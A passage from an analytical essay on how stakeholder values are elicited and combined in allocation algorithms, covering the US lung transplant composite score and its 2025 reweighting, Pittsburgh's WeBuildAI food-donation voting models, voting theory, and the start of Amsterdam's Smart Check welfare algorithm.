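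Opinions varied more within each group than the group averages differed from each other. When weighing urgency against survival, both patients and transplant hospital professionals gave extreme ratings in each direction, which largely cancelled out to leave an average that leaned moderately one way. Alcorn advised the committee to look at pairs like this one, where participants agreed least, and to read the comments alongside the numbers.

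In the comments, participants raised objections that they could not express through the ratings. One rejected the choice between urgency and survival, arguing that what matters is the difference between survival with a transplant and survival without one. Household B makes the same claim in the rent fund, but participants could not select it in the comparison. Another thought one year was too short a period for measuring survival and wanted three to five. A third gave urgency an extreme rating but admitted to not quite understanding what priority for one-year survival meant.

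Alcorn also had to decide how much each group should count. Counting every participant equally would have let the hospital professionals dominate, so for the comparison with existing policy Alcorn gave each of the six groups an equal share. As a result, each member of the general public counted nearly nine times as much as each hospital professional. Either method can be defended, but the participants had no say in which one was used.

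### The weights hidden in the old rules

The tiers had no explicit weights, so the OPTN hired the research firm RTI International to infer the weights they implied. Its analysts used records of past match runs to estimate which points system would have ranked candidates in roughly the same order. The OPTN called this a revealed preference analysis and kept the result as a fallback policy in case the community deadlocked over new weights.

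Distance came out at 81 per cent and urgency at 7. These figures depend on the range of distances compared, which makes it look as if the old policy gave almost no weight to illness. The analysts compared a candidate at the donor's hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away, farther than surgeons would normally fly a pair of lungs. If the effect of distance were uniform across that range, a gap of 500 nautical miles would be worth about nine points. Alcorn notes that with less extreme distances, proximity still outweighed every other factor, but by far less.

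The same problem affects any weight, including those that participants supplied. A weight is the value of moving from the bottom of a scale to the top, so it means little until somebody fixes both ends. If people are asked whether urgency is more important than distance, but aren't told how much urgency or how many miles, they have to imagine the ends of each scale.

The table shows the inferred weights, the answers of the Lung Committee and the community, and the weights that the OPTN eventually used. All figures are percentages, and some columns do not add up to exactly 100 because of rounding.

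| Attribute | Old policy, inferred | Committee, 2020 | Community, 2020 | From March 2023 | From May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 7 | 27 | 18 | 25 | 23.6 |
| Survival | 3 | 10 | 19 | 25 | 23.6 |
| Biology | 5 | 19 | 18 | 15 | 14.2 |
| Under 18 | 4 | 26 | 22 | 20 | 18.9 |
| Past living donor | none | 9 | 11 | 5 | 4.7 |
| Placement efficiency | 81 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 15 |

The table gives the committee's weight on biology as 19 per cent. Alcorn prints 10, but the column would then add up to 91. Elsewhere Alcorn gives a total of 54 per cent for the committee's three equity attributes (biology, youth and past donation), which implies 19 for biology.

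### How the committee reached its weights

The Lung Committee, made up of transplant doctors, other specialists and some patients, compared three sets of numbers (the old policy's, its own and the community's) with the requirements of federal law and concentrated on where they diverged. It never planned to adopt the community's average. Staff gave members a tool that showed how any change in the weights would reorder the candidates in three real match runs. Staff also warned members that they might have to argue for the view they opposed. The committee aimed to agree on a few scenarios that the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, which analyses the OPTN's data, could simulate.

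The largest gap was over urgency and survival. Committee members had split the weight between them about 75 to 25, favouring urgency even more than the old score did, while several community groups had split it about evenly. The final weights are 25 per cent each. Simulation also favoured an even split. *Revising the US Lung Allocation System to Improve Patient Access to Transplant*, on the Cleveland Clinic's medical news site Consult QD, reprints 2022 results by Valapour and colleagues in which transplants per patient-year rose most with equal weights for urgency and survival and 10 per cent for efficiency. Because the simulation and the community's answers both supported equal weights, we cannot tell how far the committee would have followed the community alone.

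Other final weights differ from both the committee's and the community's answers. The committee and the community each gave urgency and survival a combined 37 per cent, but these factors make up half of the final score. The committee gave past living donors 9 per cent and the community gave them 11, but their final weight is 5. Survival counts for 25 points, whereas the midpoint between the two groups' answers would have been 14.5.

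The measure of survival also changed, from the first year after a transplant, which participants weighed in 2020, to five years in the final score. Some of them had asked for this, and an attendee at the committee's October 2020 meeting suspected that others had been thinking of the longer term anyway. Still, the survival weight now applies to a different measure from the one participants were asked to weigh.

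So the exercise was consultation, in Arnstein's terms, and the OPTN could set the answers aside, as Amsterdam could with its participants' advice on the welfare check. In *Medical Governance* (2010), the political scientist David Weimer took a more favourable view of how the OPTN works. He argued that a private body in which people who know transplantation write the rules is nimbler than a public agency and better at basing decisions on evidence, while remaining more accountable than a business. On this view, the committee's freedom to depart from an average is a strength, because the same people who argue about values can call for a simulation and revise a rule when the data go against it. The argument depends on the specialists' evidence having some influence on the final decision.

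### After March 2023

A February 2026 review, *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, reports on early national and multicentre analyses of the composite score. Transplant rates rose, waiting list mortality fell, and lungs travelled farther, with no loss in short-term survival after transplant. Access also seems to have improved for women, short candidates and some people with many antibodies.

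These analyses compare outcomes before and after the change, and the OPTN switched the whole country at once, so no region kept the old rules to serve as a control. Other things changed in the same years. Surgeons gained better machines for preserving lungs outside the body, for instance, and if hospitals listed healthier candidates, mortality would fall under any score. A representative of the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the OPTN, said in 2025 that nobody could credit the improvement to the new system alone. The score may well have helped, but these analyses can't show how much.

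Candidates with blood type O did worse than the simulations had predicted. They can receive lungs only from type O donors, whereas type O lungs can go to candidates of any blood type. The old tiers protected type O candidates by offering lungs first to people with the same blood type as the donor. The composite score replaced that protection with points, and an error in the simulation led the committee to overestimate how well those points would work. The OPTN corrected the blood type points in September 2023, six months after the launch.

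No participant in 2020 had asked for type O candidates to be put at a disadvantage. The mistake was an empirical one about what effects the weights would have, and asking people about their priorities does not help predict those effects. The points system made the repair fairly quick, because the OPTN could change one rating scale without rebuilding the tiers. According to the 2026 review, however, type O candidates are still at a disadvantage.

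### Lungs allocated out of sequence

A ranking matters only if staff follow it, and procurement organisations sometimes skip candidates to offer an organ to someone farther down the list, often because they fear it will go to waste while hospitals deliberate. The OPTN calls this allocation out of sequence. It is a form of override, and the candidates who are skipped usually never learn of it.

In October 2025 HRSA presented a preliminary analysis in which a rise in out-of-sequence lung allocation coincided with the introduction of the composite score. About 15 per cent of lungs were allocated out of sequence in 2024. The Board told the Lung Committee to propose changes, and the committee met on 17 November to consider simulations the registry had produced in a hurry.

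All the options made distance count for more. One raised the weight on efficiency to 18 per cent. Another raised it to 15 per cent and made the points fall more steeply, to a quarter of the maximum, between 400 and 1,000 nautical miles. A third kept the weight at 10 per cent but gave full points to every hospital within 100 miles. Each cut the typical journey by about 100 nautical miles. The first two also reduced the median number of transplant centres among the first 25 places on the list from 16 to 14, which should mean procurement staff have fewer hospitals to call.

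With the 15 per cent option, simulated deaths on the waiting list rose slightly, but the rise was within the confidence intervals and may have been due to chance. Transplant rates might also fall slightly for children and for the shortest candidates, whose rates were already the lowest. A registry representative pointed out that short stature mostly affects women, and that the disadvantage multiplies for short women with blood type O.

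HRSA's best evidence was a comparison between regions, which is better than comparing compliance before and after the composite score was introduced. According to the committee's meeting summary (OPTN, 2025), HRSA's representative said that compliance had fallen in the Northeast and Midwest, where the score had changed allocation most, but not in the West, where it had changed little. The representative also argued that patients are entitled to an orderly list, that skipping had affected about 90 per cent of people waiting for organs of all kinds, and that it exposed the OPTN to lawsuits. The representative added that the composite score was designed so that the OPTN could adjust it when problems appeared.

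Committee members answered that out-of-sequence allocation had already dropped over the previous two months with no change to the score, perhaps because everyone was watching. The Board had also approved other efficiency measures that had not yet taken effect. One member calculated that because hospitals get an hour for the initial offer and then 30 minutes for each candidate, offers for 20 candidates can take 11 hours, however close their hospitals are. The registry's representative agreed that wider sharing and skipping were correlated, but warned that more weight on distance could increase skipping, as centres tried to make up for the access that their short and type O patients had lost.

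Another member asked whether being skipped by staff makes a candidate more likely to die, and whether the new weights would raise or lower that risk. The committee had no data on this, although the case for trading medical points for compliance depends on the answer.

All twelve members who voted chose to leave the weights unchanged and keep monitoring. The vice chair then asked which option they would pick if the Board insisted on acting. Nine chose 15 per cent and three abstained.

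Three days later the Board adopted 15 per cent as an emergency measure, by 30 votes to 2. The Board's meeting summary (OPTN, 2025) notes the committee's unanimous discomfort and the improving trend. According to the summary, the Board discussed urgency, whether the improvement would last once people stopped watching, and plans to extend composite scores to other organs. The summary does not include a direct answer to the committee's objections. The fallback vote made the Board's task easier because the specialists had ranked 15 per cent above the alternatives, even though they had not voted to adopt any of them.

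The two sides disagreed partly about facts, mainly whether distance causes skipping, and a few more months of data would have helped with that. But they also gave different weight to keeping the order of the list. HRSA treated breaking that order as wrong in itself. Several committee members saw it as a harm to weigh against deaths, and one thought some skipping was necessary to keep lungs from going to waste. Nobody had been asked about that choice in the 2020 exercise.

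### What five points do to a ranking

The new policy takes the extra five points for efficiency from the other attributes in proportion to their weights, so each of those weights is multiplied by 85/90. Urgency and survival both fall from 25 to 23.6 and so remain equal, as the committee had left them. But every medical attribute loses a good deal of weight relative to efficiency, which covers distance. Efficiency used to be worth 40 per cent as much as urgency and is now worth about 64 per cent as much.

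Suppose two candidates are waiting for the same lungs. The first has 40 points from the other attributes but is far away, with an efficiency rating of 0.2. The second has 33 points and is close by, with a rating of 0.8.

| | Far candidate | Near candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Old weights | 40 + 0.2 × 10 = 42 | 33 + 0.8 × 10 = 41 |
| New weights | 40 × 85/90 + 0.2 × 15 ≈ 40.8 | 33 × 85/90 + 0.8 × 15 ≈ 43.2 |

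The far candidate was one point ahead and is now more than two points behind, though neither person's health has changed. Their order reverses when the weight on efficiency rises above about 11.5 per cent. This calculation holds the ratings fixed, but the OPTN also replaced the distance scale, which will change some ratings.

The change lowers the maximum scores for blood type and height only slightly, from 5 points to 4.72 each. Patient groups have described it as taking points from people with a rare blood type or short stature, but its larger effect on them is indirect. Because they match few donors, they depend on lungs from far away, and they now compete for those lungs with nearby candidates who can collect up to five more points for efficiency.

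### Comments after the decision

Under the Board's resolution, the change had to go out for public comment within six months of taking effect. It would expire after twelve months unless the Board adopted, amended or replaced it after receiving the comments.

The OPTN had also acted before inviting comments in November 2017, when it introduced the 250-mile circle within days of a lawsuit. That rule took effect at once, but the 2025 emergency measure took effect on 7 May 2026, more than five months after the vote. The comment period ran from 20 May to 3 July, according to the Board's May summary (OPTN, 2026). The delay was long enough for the OPTN to have held a six-week comment period before the measure took effect.

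Patient groups had tried to get involved earlier. In February the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026), a patient charity, wrote to HRSA and the OPTN to ask for clarification of the process, including when the public could comment and how the OPTN would put the change into effect. More than 20 organisations supported the letter. The charity's *An Urgent Advocacy Update on Lung Allocation Changes* also stressed that the transplant recipients on the Lung Committee had opposed the change along with the doctors.

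By the last days of the comment period, nearly 350 people had sent the Board comments through the charity's website. Many of the comments share the same paragraphs, with a sentence or two about the sender's own life. They show that the opposition could organise, but they are no more representative of the community than the 196 participants were. The International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation also objected. In a statement that the Lung Transplant Foundation quotes, it said the OPTN had shown neither that the problem was large enough nor that the remedy worked.

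Some of the more useful comments came from two organ procurement organisations, which stood to gain from easier placement. LifeLink of Georgia accepted that the Board has the final say and that skipping is a real concern, but asked the Board to explain why it had departed from its specialists' recommendation and how it would watch for harm. Infinite Legacy supported the aim of efficiency but worried that the new weights would disadvantage its local patients, who draw more of their points from urgency than the national average.

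The Board may find it hard to tell whether the change has worked. Skipping was already declining before May 2026, so a further fall would be weak evidence. The OPTN (2026) reports that at a Board meeting on 5 June, a member asked for public figures on out-of-sequence allocation for each organ, partly to judge the lung decision. HRSA's data lead replied that these were still in development. The registry had earlier cautioned that because deaths on the list are rare, harm could take a long time to show up, and that patients who wait longer may be sicker when they reach surgery without appearing in the mortality figures.

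The 15 per cent weight will lapse in May 2027, a year after it took effect, unless the Board votes again to keep the new weights. The lung policy was not on the Board's open agenda on 16 July, the first meeting after comments closed (OPTN, 2026), or on 20 August. The August agenda did include a separate policy on out-of-sequence offers, which the Board was preparing to send out for comment in September (OPTN, 2026).

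## Food donations in Pittsburgh: a model of each participant that votes

412 Food Rescue is a Pittsburgh nonprofit that moves surplus food. A shop or caterer with food close to its expiry date calls the organisation, and a dispatcher on its staff picks a food pantry, shelter or other charity to receive it. A volunteer who has claimed the trip on an app then drives the food there. On a busy day each dispatcher had to place more than 100 donations. Dispatchers often chose a charity that was convenient or that they remembered from a recent delivery, and 20 per cent of the charities received 70 per cent of the donations.

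The organisation wanted software that would lighten this work and spread the food more fairly, but its staff were unsure how to balance need against distance. Many donors are in wealthier areas, so sending their food to the nearest charity saves volunteers time but favours neighbourhoods that need it less. Sending it to the poorest neighbourhoods means longer drives, which makes it harder for staff to find a driver. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a year spent working out this balance with the people involved. Lee and colleagues built a separate model of each participant and had the models vote on every donation, whereas the lung committee had looked for one set of weights.

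Twenty-three participants built models: three staff members, eight employees of recipient charities, six volunteers (counting a couple who took part together as one) and six donors. Apart from the staff, they had all answered an email from 412 Food Rescue, and all but one were white. None of the charities' clients, who eat the food, took part, because the organisation had no contact details for them and the researchers reasoned that they knew little about how the food reached them. The charities' employees spoke for them instead.

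The groups wanted more similar things than the staff had expected. Each group's average model gave distance one of its three largest weights and favoured charities in greater need. Staff put much more weight than the other groups on travel time and the time since a charity's last donation. They had assumed that volunteers cared mostly about short drives, but only some did. One employee wondered whether she had been hearing mainly from people who complain. Participants disagreed about whether larger or smaller charities should come first.

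### Building a model of one person

The researchers first chose the factors that people had mentioned most often in earlier interviews and that had reliable data: travel time, number of clients, access to fresh food, median income, poverty rate, weeks since the last donation, donations in the past three months, and the type of food. They left out the type of charity and its address because these might indicate the race, sex or age of its clients. As a result, a participant who thought that shelters should come before food pantries could not build that into a model.

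Participants then compared 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary charities and chose which one should get a donation. The lung exercise had asked people to compare attributes in the abstract. Here they saw two whole cases, with specific travel times and poverty rates, and the software inferred the weights. It assumes that a participant values charity *x* at **β** · *x*, the sum of its factors multiplied by that person's weights **β**, and perceives each value with some random error. The chance of choosing *x* over *z* is then

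P(*x* over *z*) = Φ(**β** · (*x* − *z*))

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. If the two charities have equal value the chance is 50 per cent, and if *x* is ahead by one unit it is about 84 per cent. The software looks for the weights that make the person's actual answers most probable.

In another session, participants wrote their own rules by giving points to each factor, then tried the rules on a few pairs and adjusted them. Thirteen then answered another 50 to 100 comparisons, which the researchers used to retrain the learned models.

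Finally, 15 participants chose between their two models. The researchers showed both as graphs labelled only X and Y, and went through the cases where the models differed from each other or from the participant's answers to 50 new pairs. Ten people chose the learned model and five chose their own rules. One charity employee kept his rules although they matched only 76 per cent of his answers, against 90 per cent for the learned model, because he thought that policy should follow from principles and distrusted his case-by-case answers. A staff member chose the learned model. Her rules favoured poor neighbourhoods, while her comparisons, which reminded her of daily operations, favoured short trips. She found the rules appealing but decided that travel time and how recently a recipient had received a donation mattered most in practice.

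So two reasonable ways of eliciting values had produced different results for the same person. Asking her which result she endorsed seems a good way to deal with that, but it takes hours of a researcher's time per participant. The other eight participants dropped out after the first session or two, and their models voted without this review.

### Shares and votes

All but one participant thought that some groups should have more influence than others. On average they gave 46 per cent of the vote to the staff, who manage the whole operation, 24 per cent to recipient charities, 19 per cent to volunteers and 11 per cent to donors. Nearly everyone, including the donors, put donors last or joint last. The researchers divided each group's votes equally among its members, so each of the three staff models had about 15 votes out of 100 and each donor's model had fewer than two. Participants in the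 lung exercise had no say in how much each group counted.

For every donation, each model ranks all the eligible charities, and the software combines the rankings by Borda count. With *m* charities, a model's first choice gets *m* − 1 points, its second gets *m* − 2, and so on down to zero. The software multiplies these points by the model's number of votes, then adds up the results for each charity.

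Suppose three charities could take a crate of vegetables: a pantry five minutes away in an area of moderate poverty, an after-school programme ten minutes away in a well-off area, and a pantry 35 minutes away in a very poor area. The staff models rank them by driving time, with the near pantry first, the programme second and the far pantry last. All the other models give priority to need and rank the far pantry first, the near pantry second and the programme last.

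| | Staff 46, others 54 | Staff 25, others 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Near pantry | 46 × 2 + 54 × 1 = 146 | 25 × 2 + 75 × 1 = 125 |
| After-school programme | 46 × 1 = 46 | 25 × 1 = 25 |
| Far pantry | 54 × 2 = 108 | 75 × 2 = 150 |

The near pantry wins with the shares of the vote that participants chose, but the far pantry wins if all four groups have equal shares. The result changes when the staff's share passes one third. Each model's ranking stays the same, so in a case like this, choosing the shares also decides how to weigh need against distance.

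### What the dispatcher sees, and what the simulation found

The software shows the dispatcher the 12 highest-ranked charities. For each one, it gives the Borda score as a fraction of the maximum, the average rank each group gave the charity, and the factors on which it is among the top 10 per cent. The dispatcher then chooses a charity and can depart from the ranking. Almost all participants approved of this, since dispatchers know things that are not in the data, such as which charity will bake peaches into pies.

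Participants said that the process made them trust the algorithm and the organisation more. However, the study had no comparison group, and the people who built the system conducted the interviews. One volunteer called the algorithm fair but trusted 412 Food Rescue less afterwards, because she saw from the group models how little weight its staff gave to poverty, income and food access.

Lee and colleagues ran the models on 1,760 donations from five months of 2018 and compared the results with the dispatchers' actual choices.

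| | Dispatchers | Voting models |
|---|---|---|
| Median donations per charity | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to one charity | 59 | 20 |
| Share going to the half of charities that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Gini index (0 is perfectly equal, 100 is one charity getting everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate in the charity's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median household income in the area | $42,255 | $40,275 |
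| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The more even spread is the largest change but the weakest evidence about anyone's values. A program that picked charities at random spread donations even more equally, scoring 32 on the Gini index, so much of the gain may come from not relying on a dispatcher's memory. The shift towards poorer areas is smaller but more informative, because random choice would only reproduce the average level of poverty. Trips also became no longer, which is encouraging. But the simulation applied only some of the limits that dispatchers worked under, chiefly opening hours and the types of food a charity accepts. In practice, charities sometimes refuse food and volunteers sometimes pass over a trip. Lee and colleagues also didn't test a model built by the staff alone, or one with equal shares, so we can't tell from the figures how much of the improvement came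 from participation.

The researchers had built the screen into the organisation's existing records system, but in November 2019 they still described using it in the field as their next step. Later papers cite the project as an example of how to elicit and combine preferences, but do not describe dispatchers using the screen. These papers include *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) and *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025).

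### Virtual democracy

The idea of letting models vote came from a project about self-driving cars. The Moral Machine was a website that showed visitors a car with failed brakes and asked which of two groups the car should spare. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used 18 million of these answers, from 1.3 million people, to fit a model of each person. They proposed that a car should act on the models' predicted votes only if no technical solution or legal rule settled the choice. Researchers now call this approach virtual democracy.

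A car cannot run 1.3 million models in a split second, so Noothigattu and colleagues averaged everyone's weights into a single model. In 3,000 test dilemmas, they compared its choice with the winner of a Borda vote among the individual models. The two agreed 98.2 per cent of the time when there were two options and 95.1 per cent when there were ten. The averaged model therefore closely approximates a vote among the individual models, but this test doesn't show whether those models match the people. Visitors had answered only about 14 questions each, and in the researchers' own simulations, even 30 answers per person produced the right group winner only 84 per cent of the time. The researchers argued that much of the error cancels out across so many voters. They also pointed to the Pittsburgh project, where many participants answered around 100 questions and the models predicted roughly 90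 per cent of their choices.

*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) objects that this method treats survey data as a stand-in for moral facts. The objection is serious when deciding whether a car should weigh a pedestrian's sex or profession, both of which the Moral Machine recorded. I think it is weaker in Pittsburgh, where probably nobody believes there is a fact about how many extra miles of travel are justified to reach a poorer neighbourhood. That question is closer to value indeterminacy, and a vote is one legitimate way to settle it.

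Averaging also gives a minority less than its proportional share of decisions, as Feffer and colleagues found for a population of two groups with different weights. The minority's share shrinks as the groups' disagreement grows. If we picture each group's weights as an arrow, a minority of 30 per cent wins about 26 per cent of the disputes between the groups when the arrows are at right angles, and only about one in eight when they are 150 degrees apart. If the groups misreport their weights to gain an advantage, and their reports settle at a point where neither wants to change, the majority wins every dispute.

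Lee and colleagues could keep the models separate because they had only 23 voters and no emergency to handle. A participant who cares only about distance and one who cares only about poverty each get their own vote, and the donation tends to go to a charity that ranks fairly high on both lists. However, Borda count does not guarantee a minority its share of decisions. An alternative is to aim for fairness over time, so that a group with 11 per cent of the votes prevails in roughly 11 per cent of decisions. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) tests voting rules with this aim on Moral Machine data, using one model per country as the voters and 100 consecutive decisions. Such a rule would suit food donations well, because dozens arrive every day.

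Feffer and colleagues also note that Borda count does not necessarily prevent strategic voting. Lee and colleagues thought strategic voting was unlikely to matter, because each model affects so many unpredictable decisions that participants could hardly know which answers would benefit them. I find this only partly convincing, because a large food pantry that wanted more food could favour large charities in every comparison without having to predict any particular donation.

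### Why Borda count

The votes in a virtual democracy are predictions, and some are wrong. Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, asked which voting rules would still give the same result as people's true rankings. They assumed that each predicted ranking differs randomly from the person's true one, with large errors much less likely than small ones.

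A small error moves a charity a few places in one ranking, which changes its Borda score by a few points. Across many voters, such errors tend to offset each other. Kahng and colleagues proved that if two charities' true scores are far enough apart, the chance that errors will reverse their order shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. They also proved that this guarantee does not hold for a large family of other voting rules, which follow the majority in each pair of options whenever those majorities form a consistent order. Under these rules, a few wrong predictions can change which option has the majority.

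The proof assumes that the errors in different people's models are independent. Participants in Pittsburgh had said that a charity's speed in handing out food mattered, but the final factors did not include it. Every model lacks this factor, so all of them will tend to overrate slow charities, and adding voters will not correct that.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a limit on every rule that turns individual rankings into a group ranking. With three or more options, no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

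- It works for any combination of rankings that voters might have.
- If everyone ranks one option above another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how voters rank those two.
- No single voter's ranking always prevails.

Borda count fails the third. In the example with the crate of vegetables, suppose the after-school programme closes for the day. The near pantry now gets 46 points from the staff models and the far pantry gets 54 from the rest, so the far pantry wins. Nobody has changed their mind about the two pantries, but the staff models had ranked the programme between them, which cost the far pantry an extra point per vote. Opening hours change the list of eligible charities all the time, so reversals like this could happen in practice. Noothigattu and colleagues give a similar example with five options and warn that such a system "may lead to glaringly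 inconsistent choices".

Arrow's theorem does not make group decisions arbitrary or impossible. With only two options, an ordinary majority vote meets all the conditions. With more, an operator has to decide which condition to give up, and for sharing out vegetables an occasional reversal between two acceptable pantries seems a modest price. The theorem also has no bearing on who votes or how large their shares are, which made more difference in the example. (It applies equally when the voters are moral theories, as in some designs for an agent that is unsure which moral theory is right.)

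Arrow's theorem also applies only to rules that use people's rankings and ignore how strongly they feel. It doesn't apply to averaging people's weights, as in the Moral Machine project, because the average depends on the size of each person's weights. But those sizes are hard to compare between people, because the fitting method gives larger weights to someone who answers consistently than to someone who wavers. Consistent people therefore affect the average more, whether or not they care more.

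Because Borda count ignores strength of feeling, it may choose an option that many people slightly prefer over one that would do far more good. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) gives a limit on this loss for large electorates. If β measures how reliably voters pick the option they value more, the best option can be worth at most β(1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β) times as much as the Borda winner, or about five times as much when β is 5. The limit rises with β because near-certain choices give little information about how much the voter cares.

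### People who change their answers

The method assumes that participants' values are stable enough to model. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* by asking people which of two patients should get a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their details reordered so that participants would be less likely to notice the repetition.

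People gave their usual answer more than 99 per cent of the time when one patient had an obviously stronger claim. On the three controversial pairs in the larger study, which analysed 52 people, they did so 86 to 88 per cent of the time. Only five of the 52 never changed an answer. Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes, since people took longer over the answers that differed from their usual one. They changed most often when the two patients scored close together under their own weights.

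Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80 per cent of all possible pairs, only slightly more than the 74 per cent or so for models of two different people. Much of the shortfall from 100 per cent for the same person arises because sixty answers do not determine a model exactly. Even a simulated participant who followed one fixed rule scored only 88 to 89 per cent. Real change in how people decided therefore accounts for perhaps seven to nine percentage points of the shortfall.

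In a vote among models, random changes in a person's answers act much like prediction error. Borda count is robust to them when scores are far apart, but less so when a decision is close. In one of the kidney pairs, the leading patient received 52.9 per cent of all choices, and the result might have been reversed in a different week. Unstable answers also affect training, because answers are least stable in the close cases, which reveal most about where a person's preference switches from one option to the other. Boerstler and colleagues conclude that one session may be enough when stakes are low or preferences are clear, but that policies on matters as serious as kidney allocation should not rely on studies that ask each question only once.

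Someone who wavers between the two patients may be indifferent, or may see them as on a par, in Chang's sense. Slightly improving one patient's prospects and asking again, as in the Small Improvement Argument, would help to distinguish these cases. People also change their answers because they have reconsidered, and merely repeating the questions does not show whether they did so or were in a passing mood. One Pittsburgh volunteer noticed that she had sometimes favoured large charities and sometimes small ones, decided that size should not matter, and used the next round of comparisons to check whether she could stick to that. Lee and colleagues had planned the repeated sessions to encourage this kind of reconsideration.

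*Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024), which also used preferences gathered over two weeks, found that models of individuals predicted choices better than group models or models built around stable preferences. This favours the Pittsburgh approach of one model per person, at least for prediction.

### Reasoning that a weighted sum misses

A model can predict someone's answers and still misrepresent their reasons. Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should get a kidney and asked them to explain their choices. Half used thresholds or other patterns that a simple weighted sum cannot express. Several had heard that patients on dialysis begin to die after about five years, so they ignored time on the waiting list until it reached that point and then gave it great importance. Some cared whether a patient had any dependents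 but not how many. Others ignored small differences between patients and compared them only on the larger ones. Four people changed their opinions during the interview, and six said they were unsure of their judgements. The sample is small, and people don't always describe their own reasoning accurately, but the patterns are specific enough to take seriously.

A weighted sum gives every extra year of waiting the same value. For someone with a five-year threshold, it overvalues the early years and undervalues the fifth. Keswani and colleagues name the Pittsburgh project among those that rely on stable preferences and weighted sums.

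The designers had tried alternatives to this linear model. Several participants preferred medium-sized charities to both small and large ones, which a straight line cannot represent. A model with squared terms captured the shape of these preferences better but predicted slightly fewer answers correctly. Decision trees and neural networks did no better, probably because about a hundred answers per person are too few to fit a complicated model. The simple model was also the easiest to explain.

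The rules that participants wrote themselves answer Keswani and colleagues better, since a rule can include a threshold. Four of the five people who chose their own rules did so because the rules weighed the factors better than the learned model, which had picked up patterns they disagreed with, such as giving more points for every increase in size. A designer who looked only at accuracy would have kept many of those learned models. The difference would matter if a charity that had been passed over asked why, because the factors highlighted on the dispatcher's screen might not be the ones that had influenced the participants.

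### Aggregating values instead of choices

Some researchers want to combine the values behind people's choices so that an operator could apply the result to new problems. *Finding our common moral values* (Abia, Serramia and Alonso, 2025) defines a value system as a set of values ranked by priority. It represents the meaning of each value as a score from −1 to 1 for doing or not doing a given action in a given context.

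Combining people's priorities is not enough, because people can mean different things by the same value. Two people may both put security first, while one thinks it requires widespread gun ownership and the other thinks it requires strict gun control. A group of such people would rank security highest, yet an averaged meaning might suit none of them. Abia and colleagues know of only one published method that combines meanings as well as priorities, by Lera-Leri and colleagues, and note that nobody has studied its formal properties. They suggest that personal meanings are safe to combine when people differ slightly, but not when they hold opposite views. They also suggest looking for the shared value system whose decisions would differ least from those of the individual systems.

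The Pittsburgh models avoid this problem because they vote on charities. Participants can rank the same list even if one understands need as poverty and another as poor access to fresh food. The votes give 412 Food Rescue a ranking for each donation but no agreed definition of need, which it might want if it were deciding where to recruit new charities.

Value systems might also help represent people who do not take part. Abia and colleagues discuss participatory budgets, in which residents vote on how to spend public money. About 6.5 per cent of Paris's population voted in 2023, and some studies suggest that voters in these schemes tend to be wealthier. Serramia and colleagues combined participants' votes with a value system representing the whole society, and found that a budget could largely satisfy both the participants and the wider society. For the food project, this would mean finding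 out what the charities' clients value and counting it alongside the 23 models.

*Representative Social Choice* (2024) treats the gap as a sampling problem, in which decisions based on a sample of people and issues should represent the whole population. One of its examples is training large language models on human ratings. Statistical guarantees that such decisions are representative usually depend on how the sample was drawn, and the Pittsburgh participants were volunteers who replied to an email. More comparisons from each of them would improve the existing models but would not show what the clients want. Lee and colleagues planned to recruit clients for the next version.

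## Amsterdam's welfare check: choosing a fairness measure while a citizens' council says stop

Amsterdam consulted the people its software would assess, whereas the people who ate the donated food in Pittsburgh had no part in designing the software that distributed it. In late 2021, Amsterdam showed a council of welfare recipients and their advocates its plans for Smart Check, an algorithm that would select social assistance applications for closer investigation. The council advised the city to stop. The city instead changed the design, spent another year working to make the algorithm treat migrants and Dutch citizens alike, tested it on real applicants in 2023, and abandoned it that November.

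Most of the detailed evidence comes from journalists whom the city allowed to examine its work. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that the city released its code and documentation, but European data protection law barred it from sharing individual applicants' records. The journalists therefore wrote tests for city staff to run on the real data, and relied on the totals the staff sent back. When the city re-ran parts of its own analysis, it could not reproduce all its earlier figures, so small differences between groups deserve little weight.

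### What a flag meant

When an Amsterdam resident applies for social assistance, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and may send it to the city's investigators. They can demand bank records, summon the applicant to city hall or visit the applicant's home unannounced. An investigation can end in a rejection, a smaller benefit or a corrected form, and it may delay the money. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which reprints a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

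Work on Smart Check began in 2019. The city wanted it to take over the caseworker's first selection so that investigators would bother fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases they opened. It also wanted the selection to be less biased. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the aim as keeping vulnerable people out of debt rather than catching as many fraudsters as possible, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. According to one internal projection, the model would spare up to 125 residents from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

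Officials had reason to be careful because the national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and nearly 35,000 parents, mostly migrants or migrants' children, were falsely accused. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that staff could inspect. It learns a separate curve for each feature, showing how much an applicant's value raises or lowers the score, and adds up these amounts. Because the curves can bend, the model can represent thresholds that the weighted sums in Pittsburgh would have missed.

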